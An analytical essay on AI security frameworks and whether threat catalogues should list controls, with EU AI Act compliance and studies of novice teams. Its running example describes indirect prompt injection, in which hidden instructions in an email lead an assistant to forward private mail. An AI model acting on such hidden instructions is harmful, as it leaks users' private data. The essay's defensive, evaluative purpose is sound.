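To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the consultation went well. Comments would be left for the next version. Companies would get a standard sooner, but the first version might contain problems that reviewers had already reported. An audit report would have to cite the version used, or a later reader might assume the company had met a stricter one.

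A company that follows a draft standard isn't legally presumed to comply with the Act. That presumption requires a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. Products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, have a partial alternative. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them.

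The same regulation postponed the duty, partly because the standards were late. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those used in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the duty only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't. The auditor therefore has to establish when the first unit of that type and model went on sale and what the provider has changed since. If the provider replaced a control after the relevant date, it would need to consider whether the change was significant enough to bring the system under Article 15.

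### Common minimums and weak choices

A framework that lists controls alongside threats gives auditors a common minimum. If it recommends human approval for risky actions, auditors at different companies can all look for it, and customers can compare the results. A threats-only framework leaves companies more room to choose weak controls. A company could respond to prompt injection by putting up a poster that tells employees to be careful, and the auditor would have only personal judgement to challenge it with. EU lawmakers had a similar worry about Article 15, and they warn in the 2026 regulation that standards and guidance need to be available in time to reduce the risk that member states will interpret the rules differently.

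A common minimum can lead companies to do only what a checklist requires. This is the usual objection to it, but separating controls from threats doesn't remove the risk. The Act left the measures open, yet Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, turns the article into actions that include yes/no items. One item is that the provider has completed and recorded tests of the system's robustness under difficult conditions. A provider could tick it even if the tests went badly.

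Checklist compliance depends more on how the requirement is worded. A useless filter would satisfy "The company filters inputs" but fail "In the latest test of 3,000 hostile emails, the assistant sent nothing to an address the employee hadn't chosen," which requires a result. However, somebody has to run the test and keep writing new attacks, and a small company may be unable to do either. Requiring only that a control exists is still worthwhile where the control leaves little room for failure, such as removing the assistant's sending function.

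Bundled frameworks can also be criticized for freezing old controls, and HITRUST's baseline is a fair test of this. Its requirements for least privilege, filtering and human intervention are broad and still match OWASP's main advice. Its threat list looks more dated because it has no separate entry for poisoning an agent's memory, which MITRE added to ATLAS in 2025. Requirements also have to stay fixed for some time, since a company can't prepare for an audit if they change halfway through. An expiry date limits the damage, but two years is a long time. Reassessing the system after any major change would help more than removing the controls from the framework.

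Separation preserves the reasoning from threat to control, the benefit its defenders claim, only if somebody wrote that reasoning down. SAFE-AI explains each threat well but lists its controls mostly as codes. An auditor may learn more from an old-fashioned bundled entry with a good paragraph on why approval helps. The Common Criteria are stricter than either because they require both the links from threat to control and the justification for them.

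A baseline of required controls is the best protection against weak choices of control, and it doesn't have to be in the threat entries. NIST publishes minimum sets of SP 800-53 controls for systems where a failure would have low, moderate or high impact. An agency can start with the appropriate set and use SAFE-AI to find what else its AI system needs. This keeps threats and controls separate, but the agency can't simply replace a required control with a weaker one. The agency could still treat the baseline as a checklist, so the auditor also needs the trace for the particular system, including a test that the control could have failed.

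## What teams without security specialists can do with each

The auditor's trace for the email assistant depends on people who can choose a control, design a test for it and judge the remaining risk. Many companies that build or buy such assistants employ no one with that training, which is the best argument for listing controls next to the threats.

Suppose a product manager and two developers have built the assistant on another company's model. They read a description of prompt injection and recognise their own product, because strangers can write to the mailbox and the assistant can send mail. Novices can often get this far. *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis* (Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study of security novices who were new to threat analysis, in which 70–80% of the threats they reported were genuine.

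Knowing what to do next is harder. If the framework describes an attack but lists no controls, the team will probably do nothing or buy the first product that promises to block prompt injection. Doing nothing is different from accepting the risk, because the team hasn't compared the risk with the cost of any alternative. The product may filter poorly, and the team may never learn that removing a permission would have been cheaper and safer.

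For this argument to hold, the listed controls only have to improve on what the team would have done alone. The table below shows 100 hypothetical teams of this kind, using the earlier figures for the assistant and assuming that a filter stops half of the leaks. The numbers of teams are invented.

| What the team does | Expected loss per year | Teams, if the entry has no controls | Teams, if the entry lists controls |
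|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20,000 euros | 60 | 30 |
| Buys a filter | 10,000 euros | 30 | 20 |
| Requires approval for new addresses | 1,000 euros | 10 | 50 |
| **Average loss per team** | | 15,100 euros | 8,500 euros |

If approval also stopped only half of the leaks, the averages would be 16,000 and 13,000 euros, so even mediocre advice would help. But the whole gain depends on the guess that listing controls moves 40 teams in every 100 towards approval. The case for bundling needs evidence that teams behave this way.

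### The same team with three frameworks

With Cisco's December 2025 catalogue, the team finds an entry for indirect prompt injection and can trace the attack from the mailbox to the sending function. The entry lists no controls, so the team has to find out for itself that approval steps and narrower permissions are common responses. It could easily conclude that only the model's supplier can fix the problem.

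The 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 offers seven strategies on the same page. The developers can carry out at least two of them, limiting permissions and requiring human approval, without changing the model. They still have to decide which actions need approval. Writing to a new address surely needs it, but replying to a customer who has written once before is less clear. OWASP also recommends simulated attacks, but it doesn't explain that stopping all of 300 hostile emails in a test supports a much weaker claim than stopping all of 3,000.

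In MITRE ATLAS, the team can follow links from prompt injection to its controls, one of which is training that aligns a model with safety policies. A specialist would see at once that this training is mostly the model supplier's job, but the team has to work that out. The links are very helpful to a reader who starts from the threat, but less so to a novice who starts from the list of controls, because they don't know which names to look for.

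| Decision | Threats only | Bundled entry | Linked lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the threat apply to us? | Description helps | Description helps | Description helps |
| What could we do about it? | Unaided | Strategies on the page | Controls one click away |
| Which controls are our job, and which the supplier's? | Unaided | Mostly unaided | Unaided, unless the records name roles |
| Which control comes first? | Unaided | Unaided | Unaided |
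| Which actions need approval? | Unaided | Told "high-risk" ones | Unaided, unless a linked control covers it |
| How do we test the result? | Unaided | Told to test, but not how much | Unaided, unless a linked control covers it |
| Can we live with the remaining risk? | Unaided | Unaided | Unaided |

Bundling and linking both help with the second decision, which is probably the one the team is least equipped to make. Several of the other decisions depend on facts about the company, such as who writes to it and how much harm a leak would do. The team knows these facts better than any framework's editors do, though it may not realise that they matter.

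### Experiments with air traffic professionals

The closest thing to a controlled test comes from air traffic management. *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) compared people without security expertise who used catalogues with security experts who had none. It reported that both groups identified threats and controls of the same quality. If so, a team without a security specialist could use a catalogue to do much of a specialist's work.

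The 2023 paper by Labunets and colleagues is more cautious. It shares three authors with the earlier paper and appears to describe the same experiment more fully. Fifteen professionals from Italian air traffic companies spent two days analysing a remotely operated control tower, where staff use cameras and sensors to direct aircraft at a distant airport. An expert trained them all in the same risk assessment method. The researchers supplied a list of assets to protect, and each participant had to identify threats and choose controls.

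Independent industry experts graded the results from 1 to 5. A 2 meant the answers weren't specific to the tower, a 3 meant some of them related to it, and a 4 meant they were specific to it. A 5 required significant threats and effective controls.

| Participants | Number | Average grade for threats | Average grade for controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security knowledge, with a catalogue | 4 | 4.12 | 3.75 |
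| Security knowledge, no catalogue | 5 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| No security knowledge, with a catalogue | 6 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| No security knowledge, no catalogue | 0 | – | – |

Among people with security knowledge, those with catalogues did clearly better, and the difference was statistically significant even in such small groups. The result for people without security knowledge was inconclusive. They scored 0.3 points below the security experts who had no catalogue, within the 0.7-point margin the researchers set for calling two groups equivalent. But with only eleven people, the data could neither establish a difference nor rule out one larger than 0.7. The 2015 claim of equal quality therefore looks too strong. Labunets makes a slightly weaker claim in a doctoral thesis, describing the results as "almost the same quality".

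The empty row is a serious gap for anyone who wants to cite this experiment in favour of bundling. Everyone without security knowledge had a catalogue, so the experiment can't show that catalogues helped novices. Everyone with a catalogue had both threats and controls, so we can't tell from the grades how much each list helped.

Using a catalogue well also seems to take some expertise. Catalogue users with security knowledge scored more than a point higher than those without it, on both threats and controls. Labunets and colleagues don't report a statistical test of that gap, and the groups had only four and six members.

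Half of the professionals with catalogues used one made for air traffic management, which has 32 threats and 51 controls in 155 pages and refers to the relevant controls in each threat entry. The other half used the BSI's old IT-Grundschutz catalogues, which have 621 threats and 1,444 controls in about 2,500 pages. According to the researchers' comparison, the BSI catalogues link threats to controls in a separate section, but one participant complained that there was no direct link. Whether the links were missing or this participant couldn't find them, the effect on a novice would be much the same.

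Participants liked catalogues that linked threats to controls. One user of the air traffic catalogue said that after identifying a threat, "finding the controls was really a mechanical task." Labunets's thesis also reports that non-experts worried about navigating catalogues without such links.

In a second experiment, however, better links didn't produce better answers. Eighteen master's students, working in pairs, used the same two catalogues. They rated the air traffic catalogue as more useful, but the graders found no significant difference in the results. The pairs with the BSI catalogues scored slightly higher on controls, averaging 3.58 against 3.27. The two catalogues also differed in size and vocabulary, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of where the links were placed. *Which security catalogue is better for novices*, a 2015 workshop paper, appears to describe the same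 18 students, so it probably isn't an independent replication.

Research on security patterns, which are reusable solutions to common security problems, is also discouraging. Labunets and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Yskout and colleagues in which designers with limited security expertise did not produce more secure designs when they used such patterns.

### Seven developers and a system that reads email

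For *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues worked with a small German firm much like the company in the example. Its software reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports for them. The researchers applied three threat modelling methods to this system and compared the results with OWASP's ten threats. Seven members of the development team then read a report on the results and rated each method.

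All three methods include some help with controls, so this study has no threats-only condition either. The AI-as-a-Service framework lists threats and possible mitigations for each group of assets. ADMIn sorts attacks by whether they target a dataset, a model or an input, and gives guidance on priorities and mitigation. ThreatFinderAI looks up threats and controls in existing catalogues.

ThreatFinderAI got the highest ratings on all seven questions, including whether it provided clear mitigation actions. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues think this may be because it automates part of the work and draws on outside catalogues. ThreatFinderAI was the only one of the three with a tool, so the ratings don't show whether developers prefer linked data to bundled entries.

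The developers rated the AI-as-a-Service framework above ADMIn for finding important threats and for clear mitigations, even though it had missed prompt injection completely and ADMIn had found it in all four of the AI-assisted processes that the researchers examined. The report the developers read included this comparison. One likely reason for the ratings is that ADMIn emphasizes attacks on models, and the firm doesn't build its own. The AI-as-a-Service framework also describes its threats in more detail. Still, a team that chose it because of these ratings could have overlooked prompt injection, the main threat to a system that reads strangers' emails.

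None of the methods found excessive agency or supply chain weaknesses, and even good advice on controls doesn't help a team with a threat it hasn't identified. With the email assistant, nobody would have asked whether the assistant needs to send mail at all.

The developers said they would need checklists, short training sessions, clear ownership and a connection to their task-tracking software. "Templates would make it so much easier," one wrote. Most of these requests are for help turning an entry into a job somebody has to do, and adding controls to the entry wouldn't achieve that. The sample was only seven people at one firm, and they judged the methods from a report without using them.

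### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scores 16 frameworks on how well they deal with threats to systems in which several AI agents work together. The paper's list of threats started as about 1,700 candidates that generative AI produced from a long technical description of such systems. A certified specialist in agentic AI reviewed the candidates, and the final list has 193 main items in nine categories.

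A framework scored 1 on an item if it gave minimal guidance, 2 if its guidance was moderate or indirect, and 3 if it gave a direct and specific mitigation. Its coverage is the share of items on which it scored at least 2. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the highest coverage, at 65.3%, but gave a direct and specific mitigation for only 14.5% of the items.

OWASP covered 126 of the 193 items, with direct and specific mitigations for 28 and moderate or indirect guidance for the other 98. Its average score works out at about 1.8, below the minimum of 2 that Nguyen and colleagues expected. They also state that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category. This can't be true under the same definition of coverage, because a framework that covers 65.3% of all items must cover at least that share of one category. They presumably mean something stricter by "majority coverage".

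High coverage doesn't make a framework useful to a small team. A score of 2 counts as covered even though it means the guidance is indirect, and only a specialist can fill in what's missing. The measure also gives every item the same weight, so adding rare threats can raise a framework's score while making it longer and harder to search. The BSI's catalogues had 19 times as many threats as the air traffic catalogue, but the students did no better with them.

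The list of items doesn't fit the email assistant well, because Nguyen and colleagues told the AI to explain how each threat differs from the risks already documented for single AI systems. A framework could therefore give excellent advice on the hostile newsletter and get little credit for it.

One threat on the list, approval fatigue, does fit the assistant well. It sets in when people face so many requests that they approve them without looking, and attackers can time a dangerous request for a busy period. The auditor found this weakness in the company's approval log. The description contains no remedy, so the team would learn why its approval window was failing but not how to improve it. The description of a neighbouring threat, in which attackers hijack keyboard shortcuts in approval windows, does list remedies. One is to require a confirmation that a single keypress can't give, which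 the developers could start building straight away.

### Objections to listing controls

Generic advice may not suit the system, though the evidence is mixed. Security experts in the air traffic study complained that the suggestions in both catalogues were too general, and the non-experts' average grade of 2.5 is halfway between "not specific to the tower" and "partly related to it". Using a catalogue didn't guarantee specific answers, but the study doesn't show what the same people would have written without one, and their answers might have been worse.

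Editors can make controls easier for teams without security specialists to use by stating when each one applies. For example, a control could read, "If the system can send messages, require approval for new recipients." A team building an email tool would then know what to build, and teams whose systems can't send messages would know they can skip it.

Seeing controls early may also narrow a team's search for threats. People tend to stay too close to the first information they receive, which psychologists call anchoring. A team that starts with a page about filters might spend its whole meeting on hostile text and never consider that the assistant could send private mail to the wrong person.

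Some experts share this concern, or at least work in a way that avoids it. One participant in Labunets and colleagues' focus groups said that the catalogue "should be used after the brainstorming", and another agreed that it was more useful for checking one's ideas. These are professional opinions that the experiments didn't test. The graders judged the quality of the answers, not how widely participants had searched. The researchers had good reason not to count threats, because participants could have copied any number from the catalogues.

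One professional who worked without a catalogue noticed that colleagues using a large one kept returning to the same two or three items. This looks like anchoring, but the professional thought the colleagues were struggling to find their way around it.

A threats-only list can also narrow a team's search for threats. None of the three methods in the German study would have prompted a team to consider excessive agency. The simplest remedy is for the team to list threats itself before opening the catalogue. A website could help by hiding the controls until the reader asks for them.

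Readers may also assume that the listed controls are sufficient. An auditor can question whether following the list is enough, but a small company may have no auditor. None of these studies measured whether following a list made people stop work too early. They do show that novices' impressions can be misleading. The students preferred a catalogue that didn't improve their results, and the developers preferred a method that had missed prompt injection.

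A framework can best guard against false confidence by stating next to each control what it fails to stop, as SAFE-AI does in its residual risk column. Leaving the controls out would probably make false confidence more likely, because the team would then rely on advertising from vendors, who have little reason to dwell on a filter's weaknesses.

### Help without merging the lists

Editors can keep threats and controls in separate lists and still spare novices most of the searching. CoSAI's Risk Map, for example, attaches personas, or roles, to its risks. The email team uses someone else's model, so a page filtered by persona could leave out work that only the model's creator can do, such as adversarial training. This helps the team decide which controls are its own job, a question that neither OWASP's entry nor the ATLAS links settle. A persona doesn't show which of the remaining controls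 should come first, and it can mislead a team with more than one role, such as one that has retrained a supplier's model on its own emails.

A role-based guide goes further by giving one group of readers its own document. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore did this for system owners in October 2025, when it released for consultation an addendum on securing agentic AI to its general AI security guidelines. Owners map an agent's workflow to find the risks, and the addendum offers controls for them and includes examples such as a coding assistant. Starting with the workflow suits the email team, because a map would show the newsletter's path from the mailbox to the sending function before anyone discussed filters. The disadvantage is that someone has to maintain the guide as well as the catalogues it overlaps with.

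A generated view avoids most of that extra work. The editors maintain linked lists, and a program assembles a page for each reader from the relevant records. After a few questions about the email assistant, the page might look like this:

| Part of the page | Text | Where the program finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hidden instructions in an email can make the assistant forward private mail | Threat record |
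| Why you see this | Your system reads outside email and can send messages | The team's answers |
| What to do | Remove the sending function, or require approval for new addresses | Control records |
| Who does it | The assistant's developers | Persona |
| What can still go wrong | Employees may approve messages without reading them | Note on the link |
| How to check | Plant hostile emails and count the leaks | Control record |

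The team sees a bundled entry, short enough to paste into the task-tracking software that the German developers mentioned. The note on what can still go wrong has to be attached to the link between the control and the threat, because it is about using that control against that threat. A framework whose links are only references, without notes, couldn't produce this entry.

HITRUST already chooses requirements, and ThreatFinderAI already lists threats, based on the team's system. Any program that does this needs correct answers about the system. If the team forgets that its assistant can send email, the team may never see the page on leaks, which it might have found by browsing a complete catalogue.

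Generative AI can both select the records and write the page. Grofsky (2025) built AegisShield, a tool for small organisations that combines a language model with MITRE ATT&CK and current threat data, and compared over 8,000 threats it generated with 243 from 15 published case studies. The generated descriptions were easier to read than the experts' and similar in meaning, and the tool linked 85.4% of its threats to ATT&CK techniques. These results measure the text, so testing whether such pages help would require giving them to teams like the one with the email assistant, giving other teams only the threats, and having independent experts grade the controls each team chose.
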